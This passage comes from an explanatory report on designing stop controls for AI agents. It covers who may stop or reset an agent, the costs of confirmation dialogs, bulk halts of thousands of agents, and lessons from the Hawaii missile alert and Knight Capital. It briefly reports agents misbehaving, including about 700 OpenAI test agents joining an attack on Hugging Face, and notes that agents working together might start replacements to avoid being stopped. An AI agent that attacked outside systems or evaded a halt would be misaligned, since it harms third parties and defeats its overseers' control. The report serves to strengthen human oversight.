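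Ariel Parnes of the security company Mitiga made a better criticism in Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, saying that a brake "doesn't tell you when to press it" and that the hard part is knowing in time which agent to stop. The incidents at OpenAI and AISI support this, since most of the delay came before anyone tried to stop anything. CrowdStrike seems to agree, as it announced at the same conference that it would buy Fiddler, whose software shows what agents did and why. The brake is still just as necessary, because Yue knew which agent to stop and when, but still had to run to stop it.

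### Size, distance and a fixed place

Fitts's law, named after the psychologist Paul Fitts, estimates how long a person takes to move a pointer to a target. Interface designers often use it in this form:

movement time = a + b × log₂(distance ÷ width + 1)

The constants a and b depend on the person and the device. For a mouse, 0.2 seconds and 0.15 seconds are plausible values.

| | Small icon in a far corner | Large button nearby |
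|---|---|---|
| Distance | 1,200 pixels | 300 pixels |
| Width | 16 pixels | 100 pixels |
| log₂(distance ÷ width + 1) | 6.25 | 2 |
| **Movement time** | **1.14 seconds** | **0.5 seconds** |

The large button saves about 0.6 seconds. In that time, the price agent writes about one wrong price, and forty copies write about 50. The fresh login and three menus take 55 seconds, so a designer should deal with those before the button's size.

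Size matters more for accuracy than for speed. Someone with shaking hands may miss a 16-pixel icon and hit whatever is next to it, especially on a phone, so the stop should not be next to the reset. Under the formula, a button twice as far away takes the same time to reach if it is twice as wide, so a designer can make the stop larger and move it away from controls that people use all day.

Fitts's law assumes that the person already knows where the target is, so keeping a stop button in a fixed place matters more than putting it close by. In OpenClaw's web chat, the stop button occupies the same place as the send button and turns back into a send button when the agent finishes a reply, so someone who clicks a moment too late may send a half-written message. The Openclaw Newsletter lists a fix for a bug that left the red stop button on the screen after the reply had ended, which could make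 users think the agent was still working.

A stop button should have its own fixed place on every page and never change into another control. It should also remain usable while the agent is idle or paused.

A keyboard shortcut removes the need to move a pointer and helps people who can't use a mouse. But the same key can do different things in different windows. Escape might close a dialog box while the agent keeps running, so the screen has to show at once that a stop is under way. A shortcut that stops every agent may reasonably require a second press.

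### Away from the desk, and when the console is down

Yue had her phone and a working chat app, but she didn't have a page with a button that went straight to the software controlling the agent. The shop's page should open from the alert and work on a small screen and a slow connection. If it is available only on the company's internal network, the person on call has to connect to that network first, which adds another hidden step.

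The main console can also fail, sometimes for the same reason as the agents. In Google's outage of June 2025, the software that checks permissions crashed, and a stop button that depended on that check might not have worked either. A backup route should share as little as possible with the console, so it should use a different login, a different network and preferably a different region.

Yue had a good backup because she could get to the machine and stop everything on it. Nobody at the shop can run to a data centre, but the support manager can sign in at the mail provider's website and revoke the email agent's key. The address and the steps should be on paper or on a phone, because the shop's internal wiki may be down too. Somebody should also test the steps every few months to make sure the login still works and belongs to a current employee.

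A stop can come from people with no access to the agent. Perez points out that in the July 2026 incident, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion into its systems without knowing that the agents were OpenAI's. He argues that the law should require the ability to stop an agentic system at each place where someone could halt it, so that no single route is essential.

### Who may press it

Perez mainly argues that a stop is more an institutional practice than a device. Besides what can technically be stopped, he asks who may stop it, what evidence justifies stopping it and whose knowledge counts. He compares four settings where the answers differ.

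| Setting | Who can stop it | What makes stopping hard |
|---|---|---|
| Escalator | Anyone present | Very little, as the danger is visible and a stop is generally safe |
| Process plant | Trained operators, in a set order | An abrupt stop can cause the release it was meant to prevent |
| Railway | Drivers or passengers, with coordination across the network | Halting one train affects others |
| AI agents | Unsettled | Control is split among developers, cloud companies and users |

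The shop's agents belong in different rows, not all in the last one. The email agent is much like the escalator, since anyone can notice it sending a fifth apology, and stopping it does little damage. The refund agent is more like the plant, because a sudden stop can leave orders cancelled but not refunded. The agent that checks orders for fraud is like the railway, because other agents wait for its results.

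Letting many people stop an agent saves the time it takes to find someone with authority. An employee who notices the duplicate emails first can stop them at once, even if the manager is at lunch. Restricting the permission to a few people prevents others from stopping healthy agents by mistake, or possibly on purpose. For example, a thief with a stolen staff account could halt the fraud checks and then place an order.

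Perez calls the two opposite failures non-activation and wrongful activation. Both happen with escalators, where a sudden halt can injure riders. His Massachusetts example also shows that permission alone isn't enough. Two riders pulled briefly at the trapped man and moved on, and a transit employee eventually stopped the escalator. An employee who has never used the shop's stop button may hesitate in the same way, so broad permission should come with some practice.

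Perez's own evidence only partly supports his emphasis on institutions. For agentic systems, the gap he found was mostly technical. He also found that stops became more likely as systems became more autonomous, though he treats this as an early indication. A company whose agents have no working stop should therefore build one before it debates who may use it.

### Letting many people stop and few reset

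One compromise is to let many people stop an agent but only a few reset it. A mistaken stop then does limited harm, and nobody can restart a faulty agent just because its absence is inconvenient. However, mistaken stops last longer when fewer people can reset the agent.

Suppose that letting all the support staff stop an agent saves five minutes in each of the year's four real incidents but causes one mistaken stop a month. An idle agent costs the shop $1 a minute. As before, duplicate emails do $2 of harm a minute and wrong prices do $600.

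| Per year | Email agent | Price agent |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that faster stops prevent | $40 | $12,000 |
| Cost of mistaken stops, if a reset takes 2 minutes | $24 | $24 |
| If a reset takes 20 minutes | $240 | $240 |
| If a reset takes 6 hours | $4,320 | $4,320 |

Broad permission to stop the price agent is worthwhile even if a mistaken stop at 2am isn't reset until 8am. For the email agent, it is worthwhile only if a reset takes less than about three and a half minutes, so the few people allowed to reset it must include someone who is awake. These figures exclude deliberate misuse, which is hard to quantify and is the main reason to treat some agents differently.

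A rule for the shop might look like this:

| What is stopped | Who may stop it | Who may reset it |
|---|---|---|
| One run | Anyone who can see it | Any of the support staff |
| The email agent or the price agent | All support staff | The support manager or the deputy on call |
| The refund agent | All support staff, if the stop deals safely with half-finished refunds | The finance manager or the deputy on call |
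| The fraud-check agent | Two named people and their deputies | The same people, after a full login |
| The whole workspace | Managers and whoever is on call | Two managers together |

Perez also asks whose objections a person may override when stopping a system. For most of these agents, the simplest answer is to keep the stop in place while people dispute it. The price agent's owner can object and ask for a reset, but shouldn't be able to cancel the stop alone.

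The law gives little guidance on these questions. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments in the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements on stopping, and none fully sets out how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when operation may resume. The EU AI Act requires companies that use high-risk systems to suspend them in certain cases, but doesn't specify who may order the suspension.

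He describes a dispute from June 2026 that shows what can happen without such rules. The US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It contested the order, arguing that the weakness that prompted it was narrow and already known. After training a new safeguard, Anthropic restored access in stages and finished on 1 July, nearly three weeks after the order. Anthropic was able to cut off access, but it and the government disagreed about who should decide to do so and on what evidence.

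People will sometimes try to stop an agent they aren't authorized to stop. OpenClaw drops commands from senders who aren't on its approved list, according to All Things How, so a worried colleague in a group chat could send /stop and see nothing happen. The control should show that the command was refused and who can stop the agent, with a button that pages that person immediately.

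## Should a stop ask for confirmation?

If many people are allowed to stop an agent, some of them will stop it by mistake. Office software usually guards against mistakes with a dialog that asks "Are you sure?" before acting. Adding a dialog means a stop takes two actions, which breaks the machine-safety rule that a single action must be enough. But that rule doesn't settle the question for software, because a stop on a web page sits among dozens of things that people click all day and is easier to press by accident than a factory button that stands alone on its panel.

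### The two arguments

The argument for a dialog goes like this:

1. People sometimes press a stop by mistake.
2. A mistaken stop costs something.
3. A dialog gives them a chance to notice the mistake before the stop takes effect.
4. They will notice often enough to justify the extra step.

And the argument against:

1. People who stop an agent for a good reason have to answer the dialog too.
2. The agent goes on doing harm while they answer.
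3. People who see many dialogs learn to click through them without reading.
4. So a dialog delays every real stop and prevents few mistaken ones.

The first two premises on each side are hardly in dispute. The two sides disagree about how many mistakes a dialog catches, which depends a lot on the kind of mistake. If someone hits the stop button by accident, the dialog will surprise them and they will probably cancel. If they meant to stop the email agent but selected the order-confirmation agent, they will notice only if the dialog names the agent and they read it. If they wrongly believe that a healthy agent is faulty, they will confirm the stop, because they meant to stop it.

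### A test for whether a dialog pays

Some simple arithmetic shows when the dialog is worth its delay. It needs five quantities:

- *s*, the share of presses that are mistakes
- *c*, the share of those mistakes that the dialog catches
- *W*, the cost of a wrong stop
- *d*, the delay in seconds that the dialog adds
- *h*, the harm the agent does per second

A dialog pays when

s × c × W > (1 − s) × d × h

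The left side is the dialog's average saving per press from preventing mistaken stops. The right side is the average extra harm per press from delaying real ones. The illustrative figures below assume that one press in twenty is a mistake, that the dialog catches half of the mistakes and takes four seconds to answer, and that the agent does $5 of harm a second.

| | Restarting is costly | Resuming is easy |
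|---|---|---|
| Cost of a wrong stop | $2,000 | $100 |
| Saved per press | 0.05 × 0.5 × $2,000 = $50 | 0.05 × 0.5 × $100 = $2.50 |
| Extra harm per press | 0.95 × 4 × $5 = $19 | $19 |
| Does the dialog pay? | Yes | No |

With these figures, the dialog pays if a wrong stop costs more than $760.

A mistaken 20-minute stop costs the shop $20, so at the same error rates the dialog saves 50 cents per press. But it also adds 13 cents of harm per press for the email agent and $38 for the price agent. The dialog is therefore a bad idea for the price agent and makes almost no difference for the email agent.

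The share of mistaken presses can be much higher than one in twenty. When the shop let all its support staff stop an agent, it expected twelve mistaken stops and four real ones a year, so three quarters of presses would be mistakes. If nobody resets the price agent for six hours, each mistake costs $360. A dialog that caught half the mistakes would save $135 per press and add only $10 of harm. But most of the mistakes would probably be misjudgements, and if the dialog caught only 5% of all mistakes, it would save $13.50 per press, barely more than the harm it adds. Having someone on call who can reset the agent within 20 minutes would reduce the cost of mistakes far more.

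The formula also leaves out the risk that an operator may click "Stop", turn to answer the phone and not see that a dialog has opened. If this happens in one real stop out of a hundred and the agent runs for another ten minutes, the average delay rises from four seconds to ten, and the extra harm rises from $19 to $47.50. Even where restarting costs $2,000, this harm nearly cancels the $50 that the dialog saves.

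### Experiments on habituation

Habituation is a weakening response to something a person encounters repeatedly, and with warnings it starts early. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned people's brains while they looked at security warnings. Activity in the visual processing centres dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning, and dropped further after that.

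In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues tested whether habituation also changes what people do. They ran a field experiment with 102 students, who used their own Android phones. Every weekday for three weeks, the students installed and ranked three apps from an app store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each download, the store showed a warning that listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers had told the students never to install an app that requested any of four risky permissions, such as deleting their photos, and had used a quiz to check that they knew the four. The warning looked the same every time for 55 of the students, while its appearance kept changing, sometimes with an animation, for the other 47.

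| Warning | Risky apps rejected at the start | After three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Same appearance every time | 87% | 55% |
| Changing appearance | 87% | 76% |

The students saw fewer than five warnings a day on average, or about 71 over the whole experiment, so it doesn't take many warnings to produce this effect.

Vance and colleagues also showed warnings to 15 people in a brain scanner on five consecutive days while a camera tracked their eyes. Their eyes rested on each warning an average of 9.1 times on the first day and 7.4 times on the fifth. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to offset the decline.

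The recovery helps stop dialogs, because an operator who stops an agent four times a year has months to recover between them. But habituation also seems to carry over from other dialogs. In a laboratory study by Krol and colleagues, which Vance and colleagues summarise, 81% of participants ignored a download warning, and 56% of those blamed the warnings they saw every day. In another, by Sunshine and colleagues, people remembered how they had answered earlier warnings and answered new ones the same way, even when the risk was different. An operator who clicks "OK" thirty times a day may therefore click it out of habit when a dialog asks about stopping thirteen agents.

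None of these experiments involved a stop control, so they can't supply a value for *c*, only suggest how widely it might vary. The lowest figure comes from Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, who showed people the same dialog many times in quick succession and then changed its text. Only 14% noticed the change immediately.

| If a dialog catches | Saved per press when a wrong stop costs $2,000 | Extra harm per press |
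|---|---|---|
| 87% of mistakes | $87 | $19 |
| 55% | $55 | $19 |
| 14% | $14 | $19 |

On this estimate, a dialog does more good than harm if it catches more than 19% of mistakes. That seems achievable if people rarely see the dialog and most mistakes are slips.

It would be better to give stop dialogs one distinctive look, used for nothing else, than to change their appearance each time. Changing it would probably hold people's attention better. In another study, people ignored a warning less often when its answer buttons changed places at random. But with shuffled buttons, someone trying to stop an agent in an emergency would have to search for the right one every time.

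### The Hawaii missile alert

On the morning of 13 January 2018, an officer at the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency sent the whole state a false warning of an incoming ballistic missile. *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018) presents the preliminary findings of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator.

A supervisor started an unannounced drill by playing a recording to the officers on duty. The recording began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but it also included the sentence "this is not a drill". One officer, who later reported hearing only that sentence, picked the live missile alert from a menu that held both live and test messages. The software displayed the question "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?", and the officer clicked "yes".

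An officer who believed the missile was real would have answered yes to the confirmation question. The officer refused to speak to the FCC, so Wiley couldn't rule out that they had known about the drill and picked the wrong message. The question would have been little help in that case either, because its wording was the same for tests and live alerts and the software didn't show the message again before sending it. In its final report, the FCC accepted that the officer had believed the threat was real, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error*.

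Correcting the mistake took much longer than making it.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:07 | The officer sends the alert |
| 8:08 | The officer's own phone sounds the alarm, the first sign in the control room that the alert is public |
| 8:09 | The agency's director tells the governor that the alert is false |
| 8:12 | The agency cancels further transmission, which neither recalls the alert nor sends an all-clear |
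| 8:20 | The agency posts on social media that there is no missile |
| 8:27 | Staff meet to discuss how to send a correction |
| 8:31 | An official logs in to write it |
| 8:45 | The correction goes out to phones and broadcasters |

The agency knew within two minutes that the alert was false but took another 36 minutes to correct it through the same channel. It had never considered that it might send a false alert, so it had no procedure or message ready. It has since written a template. The equivalent for an agent's operator is a tested way to resume work after a mistaken stop. This makes *W* smaller, though it doesn't prevent the mistake.

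The agency also began to require two people for every alert. The Hawaii Department of Defense's *FAQs Related to the Ballistic Missile False Alert* (2018) says the rule covers both tests and real missile notifications. A second person might well have prevented this alert, since the other officers in the room understood it was a drill. But the second officer will now approve test after test, and people become habituated through that kind of repetition.

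For most stops, a two-person rule would be a mistake, because the agent keeps doing harm while the operator looks for a colleague. A missile alert is more like a reset than a stop, because it triggers many actions that are hard to reverse.

### Making a wrong stop cheap

Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, argues that people tend to avoid an emergency stop when they expect it to cause a costly interruption and a slow restart. Instead, they let the process run or find an unofficial way around the problem.

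He proposes an intervention button as a middle option between stopping a system completely and leaving it alone. It interrupts the system for a limited time, then lets it resume by itself. One of his examples is automatic braking in trucks, which can activate unnecessarily when a car joins the motorway just ahead. Some drivers switch it off at such places and then forget to switch it on again. With the button, the braking system would switch back on after a set time. He also wants interventions to be as easy to start as an emergency stop, quick to end and possible to undo.

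MuleSoft makes much the same case for its "Restore" command. It says that operators hesitate when the signs are ambiguous, but that if they can restore the agent, a false alarm causes "a few seconds of downtime rather than a weekend of cleanup", so stopping the agent on mere suspicion makes sense.

The idea is plausible, but neither source has tested it. Herrmann reasons from earlier literature and everyday examples, and acknowledges that his proposal is hard to study because nobody has built a complete version. MuleSoft is selling a product and gives no figures on how often customers stop agents wrongly or how long restoration takes. A fair test would give two groups of operators the same ambiguous alert, tell one group that a stop loses a day's work and the other that it loses nothing, and time both groups.

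If easy resumption does lead operators to decide sooner, it could matter more than the dialog. At $5 of harm a second, deciding 30 seconds sooner would save $142.50 on an average press, while the dialog saves a net $31 in the best version of the worked example.

However, an emergency stop shouldn't include Herrmann's automatic resumption. The truck's brakes should reactivate because they work properly everywhere except near the slip road, but the price agent will still be faulty when the timer runs out. For agents, it is safer to remind someone every hour that the agent is still stopped and let them decide whether to restart it.

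### Alternatives to a dialog

Designers have several other ways to guard against mistaken stops. The delays in the table are rough guesses.

| Method | Delay before the agent halts | Mistakes it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Pause first and ask afterwards | None | Slips, and a wrong target if the operator reads the question |
| Undo | None | Anything the operator notices within the time allowed |
| Press and hold | 1 second | Brushes and stray taps |
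| Second press within a few seconds | Half a second | Stray clicks and key presses |
| Typing the workspace's name | 6 seconds | Slips, and nearly every wrong workspace |

Pausing first is usually the best of these. The first press halts every run in scope and blocks new ones. The screen then shows a choice between ending those runs and letting them continue. The operator can take a minute to read it because the agent is no longer doing harm. The pause must turn into an emergency stop if nobody answers within, say, two minutes, because a pause alone isn't one. This works only if the platform can halt a run between two actions. If the platform passes a pause to the model as an instruction, pausing first would be worse than a confirmation dialog.

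Undo is similar, except that the runs end unless the operator changes their mind. It needs strict limits because it restarts runs, which an ordinary reset must never do. It should be available for only a few seconds, work only for the person who pressed the stop, and do nothing if someone else has since stopped the same agent. Undo is reasonable for a single run, but with forty runs the operator may not know what they are restarting.

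Press and hold suits a phone, where people often touch the screen by accident. It is difficult for people with a tremor and for some who use assistive software, so they need another way to stop the agent. It also doesn't help anyone notice that they are pressing the wrong button.

A second press to confirm a stop is quick only if it means the same thing everywhere, and in Claude Code it doesn't. According to Anthropic's *Interactive mode*, users kill all the background agents the current session has started by pressing Ctrl+X Ctrl+K, then pressing it again within three seconds to confirm. Anthropic still listed this among the default shortcuts in late November 2026. In March, Storyfox's *Claude Code Cheat Sheet* (2026) had listed a different key, so anyone who had memorised that key would have had to learn a new one.

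Claude Code also has an agent view, which shows all of a user's background sessions. Ctrl+X stops the selected session, but Anthropic says that a second Ctrl+X within two seconds deletes it, along with any uncommitted changes in the separate copy of the files that Claude made for the session. The software refuses to delete a session with finished work that exists nowhere else. Still, people press a key again when nothing seems to happen, so a user trying only to stop an agent could lose its work. Each key press on this screen also acts separately, so someone who uses the kill-all shortcut there out of habit may stop one session, then delete it, and leave all the others running.

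Pressing a stop again should never do anything worse than stopping. Deletion should have its own key.

Typing a name takes longest, but it is the surest way to catch a wrong target. A support engineer at the platform company who looks after 300 customers' workspaces could easily stop the wrong one. The shop's manager has only one workspace, so typing its name would only slow the stop.

These methods could fit the different scopes as follows:

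| Scope | Suitable method | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Request or run | No question, with a few seconds to undo | A mistake affects one customer |
| Workflow or agent | Pause first, with press and hold on a phone | Harm may be fast, and a mistaken pause costs little |
| Workspace, from inside the company | Pause first, with a second press for a keyboard shortcut | There is only one workspace to choose |
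| Workspace, from the platform company | Pause first, then type the name to end the runs | It's easy to pick the wrong customer |
| Region | Type the region's name | The stop affects many companies and may take minutes to spread, so six seconds matter little |
| Everything | Second press within three seconds | There is no wrong target, so only slips need catching |

A platform that can't pause may need an ordinary dialog for the wide scopes, and a way for scripts to skip it.

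### What a dialog should look like

Here are two dialogs for stopping the shop's workspace on such a platform. The name and numbers are invented.

| | Bad | Good |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Are you sure? | Stop all 13 agents in Harbour Shop (LIVE)? |
| Text | This operation may have unintended consequences. | 212 runs will end, and their records will be kept. Order confirmations and fraud checks will also stop. Two managers can reset the workspace. |
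| Buttons | "OK" and "Cancel" | "Stop 13 agents" and "Keep them running" |
| If nobody answers | The agents keep running | The stop goes ahead after ten seconds |

Like Hawaii's, the bad text is too generic and would fit any action. It also frightens the operator without describing what might go wrong. "Cancel" is the worst part, because an operator who wants to cancel the agents' work will click it and cancel the stop instead.

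The good text gives the number of agents, so someone who meant to stop one will notice the 13. The word "LIVE" distinguishes the real workspace from the practice one. In Hawaii, the software used the same screen and login for tests and live alerts. Wiley contrasts this with other products, which mark the test version with colours or watermarks. After the final report, the FCC still recommended a confirmation prompt in alerting software, along with a separate test environment and a second person, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser.

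With the ten-second limit, a stop takes effect even if the operator clicks "Stop" and looks away. Before the limit expires, the operator can cancel a mistaken click or press Enter to confirm the stop immediately.

### Confirming the reset

A reset warrants care that a stop does not, because delaying a stop lets a faulty agent do more harm. Waiting to reset an agent only keeps it idle a little longer, which costs $1 a minute at the shop. But a wrong reset allows a faulty agent to start again, and someone then has to detect the problem and stop it a second time.

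The same test applies, with *s* as the share of resets that come too early. Suppose one reset in ten comes too early, and a 30-second check catches half of those. If the price agent starts again, it does $10 of harm a second for the 175 seconds it takes to stop it, for a total of $1,750.

| | Reset of the price agent |
|---|---|
| Saved per reset | 0.1 × 0.5 × $1,750 = $87.50 |
| Cost of the delay | 0.9 × 30 seconds × $1 a minute = $0.45 |

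The check would still be worth doing if it took an hour, because the delay would cost $54. An idle hour could cost much more for the fraud-check agent, so its reset should be quicker, but still not automatic.

A reset screen should show why someone stopped the agent, what has changed since then, which other stops still cover it and what is waiting to start. If forty tickets have piled up, the person should see that number before restarting the agent. A checkbox labelled "I have checked the queue" encourages the habit that Vance and colleagues measured. Asking the person to enter the number of waiting tickets is more effective because they have to look at it.

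This is also the place to require a second person and a typed name. The second person should independently describe the fault in writing, because someone who only has to click "Approve" may do so without reading.

Confirmation protects against resets that people order, but not against software that restarts work on its own. Anthropic fixed a fault in Claude Code that made background sessions repeat a step the user had already cancelled with the Escape key, after the session had stalled and the software had restarted it. To prevent this, the platform has to store the stop outside the session, where its own restarts can't bypass it.

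## Bulk halts: stopping many agents at once

One press is enough when the faulty agents all belong to one workflow or workspace, but often they don't. A bad update to a tool can affect a few agents in each of several hundred workspaces. An operator who has only a stop button for each agent must then stop the agents one by one. The table assumes two seconds per agent, which leaves no time to search a list or answer a dialog.

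| | Agents | Time to stop them all |
|---|---|---|
| The shop's workspace | 13 | 26 seconds |
| OpenAI's July 2026 incident | About 1,200 | 40 minutes |
| Anthropic's most-used internal platform, August 2026 | About 30,000 | 16 hours 40 minutes |

The OpenAI count comes from an investigation for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents took part. They joined over several days, so fewer may have been running at any one moment. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that Anthropic's 30,000 agents were all working at the same time. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* gives the number as over 30,000.

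Agents near the end of the list keep working while the operator stops the others. If 1,200 agents take 40 minutes to stop, each runs for another 20 minutes on average, which adds up to 400 hours of unwanted work. A bulk halt that stops 20 agents a second finishes in one minute and reduces that to ten hours.

### Selecting the agents

For a bulk halt, the operator needs to describe many agents at once. Vendors of stop controls tend to advertise precision instead. Straiker's product, for example, lets users suspend individual agents or withdraw their access to particular tools, according to TechRadar, but those controls don't help much when an operator has to stop 1,200 agents.

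| Method | What the operator provides | How it can miss an agent |
|---|---|---|
| List | Names, or ticked rows on a screen | The agent is on the next page, or started after the operator made the list |
| Filter | A condition, such as "can send email" | The platform's record of the agent is wrong or out of date |
| Label | A tag that someone attached beforehand, such as "email-tool-8" | Nobody labelled the agent |

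Trading platforms have offered this kind of selection for years, but some of their features could mislead operators on an agent platform. According to *Cancel Orders* by CME Group, which runs large derivatives exchanges in the United States, users of one of its interfaces can cancel up to 500 orders at a time, but the checkbox that selects every row covers only the rows on the current screen. If an agent platform copied this and showed 50 rows per screen, an operator could tick "select all", stop 50 agents and believe that all 1,200 had stopped.

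Filters can fail without showing an error. CME Group's *RMI API Cancel Functionality* describes a command that risk managers use to cancel an account's orders. The command is case-sensitive, so a request to cancel orders for "AbCdE" leaves those for "abcde" in the market. The command that blocks new orders ignores case. A risk manager who uses the same spelling for both could therefore block an account but leave its existing orders in the market. An agent platform should match names the same way in every command and warn the operator when a filter matches nothing.

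Filters on an agent's state also need care, because "all running agents" leaves out agents whose state is unknown, and some of those may still be doing harm.

Labels are quick to use in an emergency because the agents are already sorted. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert similarly advises companies to inventory their agents, divide them into small groups and give each workload an identity. The platform should automatically attach as many labels as it can, such as the version of each tool an agent uses, because people forget. An agent that starts another should also pass on its labels.

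Even with good labels, operators have to decide how wide the halt should be. In OpenAI's incident, the 1,200 agents were among tens of thousands launched for the same series of tests, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Halting every agent labeled with that test series would have stopped them all, along with many agents that had done nothing wrong. To halt only the 1,200, operators would have had to know which ones they were, and they usually learn that after the emergency.

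### A fixed list or a rule

Suppose the platform that hosts the shop releases a faulty update to its email tool, and 1,200 agents in 300 customers' workspaces start sending duplicate emails. Each agent handles one task, so here each agent is one run. Triggers start five more agents every second.

If the operator selects the 1,200 agents and then spends 30 seconds checking the selection, another 150 start in that time. A fixed list misses these new agents, but a rule such as "every agent that uses version 8 of the email tool" includes them, because the platform checks each agent against the rule when the agent starts.

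A rule has its own weakness. If a colleague edits an agent's label during the incident, the agent may no longer match the rule and could start again without a reset. The safest design uses a rule to decide which agents the stop catches and a list to record them. Once an agent is on the list, only a reset releases it, even if its labels change.

The list also helps after the halt. Cybernews quotes Ariel Parnes of Mitiga, who says part of the difficulty is "proving afterward what it did". Doing that for 1,200 agents starts with a record of which agents were involved.

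### What the preview should show

A preview lets the operator check a selection before the halt takes effect. For the faulty email tool, it might look like this:

| Line | Example |
|---|---|
| Number affected | 1,200 of the 9,400 agents now running, in 300 workspaces |
| Starting now | 5 a second |
| Critical services included | 35 agents that send fraud warnings, 12 that send changes to hospital appointments |
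| Excluded | 4 exempt agents, with the name of the person who exempted each |
| Not classified | 18 agents with no record of which email tool they use |

The total number of agents selected is the quickest check. An operator who expects roughly a thousand agents and sees 9,400 has probably left the filter empty. If the total is 12, the filter is probably too narrow. CQG's *Emergency Controls*, a page of instructions for trading software, tells users to review their criteria with special care when they confirm a bulk cancellation. A number is more useful than a warning like that, because someone can misread their own criteria repeatedly but will notice a total far larger than expected.

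The critical services matter because a bulk halt may reach customers the operator has never heard of. IT Brew also warns that shutting down an AI model could disrupt critical services that rely on it. In the example, a missing fraud warning does much more harm than a duplicate, so the operator may want to exempt those 35 agents with one click. The platform can offer this exemption only if customers have marked their critical agents in advance.

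Exclusions need to be just as visible, since an old exemption could let a faulty agent keep running. It is harder to decide whether to stop the 18 unclassified agents, because some may be healthy and others faulty. If the fault is duplicate emails, the operator could probably leave them running and check them one by one, but if it is wrong payments, it would be better to include them in the halt.

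Reading the preview takes time, so the operator should be able to block new launches before opening it. The number of agents then stops growing, and the block does little damage if the operator decides not to go ahead with the halt.

### The order of the steps

A bulk halt should send its commands in this order:

1. Block new launches. The control plane refuses to start any agent that matches the rule.
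2. Disable triggers and schedules. Otherwise they keep sending start requests, which may pile up and all go through after a reset.
3. Clear the queues. The platform should move waiting jobs to a separate place instead of deleting them, so that someone can later decide which were legitimate.
4. Stop the running agents, beginning with any that can start or restart others.
5. List the failures.

The first step prevents a race between stopping and starting. If the halt stops 20 agents a second while triggers start five, the number falls by only 15 a second. In general, ignoring agents that finish by themselves,

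time to reach zero = agents running ÷ (stops per second − starts per second)

For 1,200 agents and 20 stops a second:

| Starts per second | Time to reach zero | Stop commands needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (launches blocked first) | 60 seconds | 1,200 |
| 5 | 80 seconds | 1,600 |
| 15 | 4 minutes | 4,800 |
| 19 | 20 minutes | 24,000 |
| 20 or more | Never | No limit |

An operator pressing buttons by hand stops one agent every two seconds, so they would keep falling further behind if triggers started five agents a second. Even the 80 seconds is optimistic, because the triggers keep starting agents after the number of running agents reaches zero.

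Only the launch block has to take effect before the software starts stopping agents. In the five-a-second case, blocking launches reduces the agents' total working time during the halt from 48,000 seconds to 36,000. But if the software then spends ten seconds disabling triggers and clearing queues before it stops any agents, the 1,200 agents work for another 12,000 seconds in total, which cancels the saving. The software should therefore send the commands in order but wait only for the launch block to take effect.

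The platform also has to stop agents fast enough for the number it runs. Stopping 30,000 agents at 20 a second takes 25 minutes. To halt them all within a minute, the platform needs to stop 500 a second or refuse all their actions at a shared point, such as a gateway for tool calls. With the gateway blocked, the agents' processes can end over the following minutes without doing more harm through it.

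### When 1,187 of 1,200 have stopped

With 1,200 agents, some failures are normal. If each agent responds correctly to a stop 99.9% of the time, and failures are independent, all 1,200 will stop in only about 30% of bulk halts. If each responds correctly 99% of the time, about 12 will fail in an average halt, and all 1,200 will almost never stop.

When 1,187 of 1,200 agents have stopped, the screen should most prominently show "13 of 1,200 agents not stopped" rather than a progress bar at 99%. It should group those 13 by the information the platform has about them, because just two or three problems often account for all of them.

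| Agents | What the platform knows | Next step to offer |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | All on one machine, which has stopped answering | Cut the machine off from the network |
| 3 | Still sending emails after the deadline | Kill their processes and revoke their credentials |
| 2 | No recent signal | Check the mail provider's log for new messages |

The 1,187 agents that have stopped should leave the main view but remain in the record. CME Group's order screen does something similar, removing orders a user has cancelled when the user refreshes the list.

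Thirteen agents left running out of 1,200 may do far more than 1% of the harm if they work together. One might, for example, be able to start replacements or hold credentials that the others used. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* argues that organisations should test a stop on agents working as a team, because tests on single agents can miss what a group can do. An agent passes such a test only if it has stopped all activity and can no longer access systems. The same two conditions would be a good basis for counting the other 1,187 agents as stopped.

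Most operators will now press the button again, so a second press must be safe. Programmers call a command idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. Stop commands can fail to be idempotent in several ways:

- The command switches an agent to its opposite state, so the second press starts it again.
- The stop includes some cleanup, such as refunding a cancelled order, and the second press refunds the customer twice.
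- A delayed copy of the command arrives after the reset and stops a healthy agent.

Giving each bulk halt its own identifier helps with all of these. The platform can then recognise a repeated command, skip any cleanup it has already done and ignore commands from a halt that someone has since lifted. CME Group requires an identifier on every cancellation request that risk managers send through its programming interface, so they can match each response to its request. If an agent has stopped but its confirmation was lost, the second command should return "already stopped", because an error would keep the stopped agent on the list of failures.

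### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Trading firms needed emergency stops for automated systems long before users of AI agents did. The best-known case of a firm that wasn't ready is Knight Capital, an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. This account follows *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order with which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) closed its case against the firm.

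In late July 2012, Knight installed new software on the eight servers of its order router, the system that sends orders to exchanges. A technician missed one server, which still had code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. When the market opened at 9:30 on 1 August, customers' orders activated the old code. The code no longer registered when a customer's order was complete, so it kept sending more orders to the exchanges.

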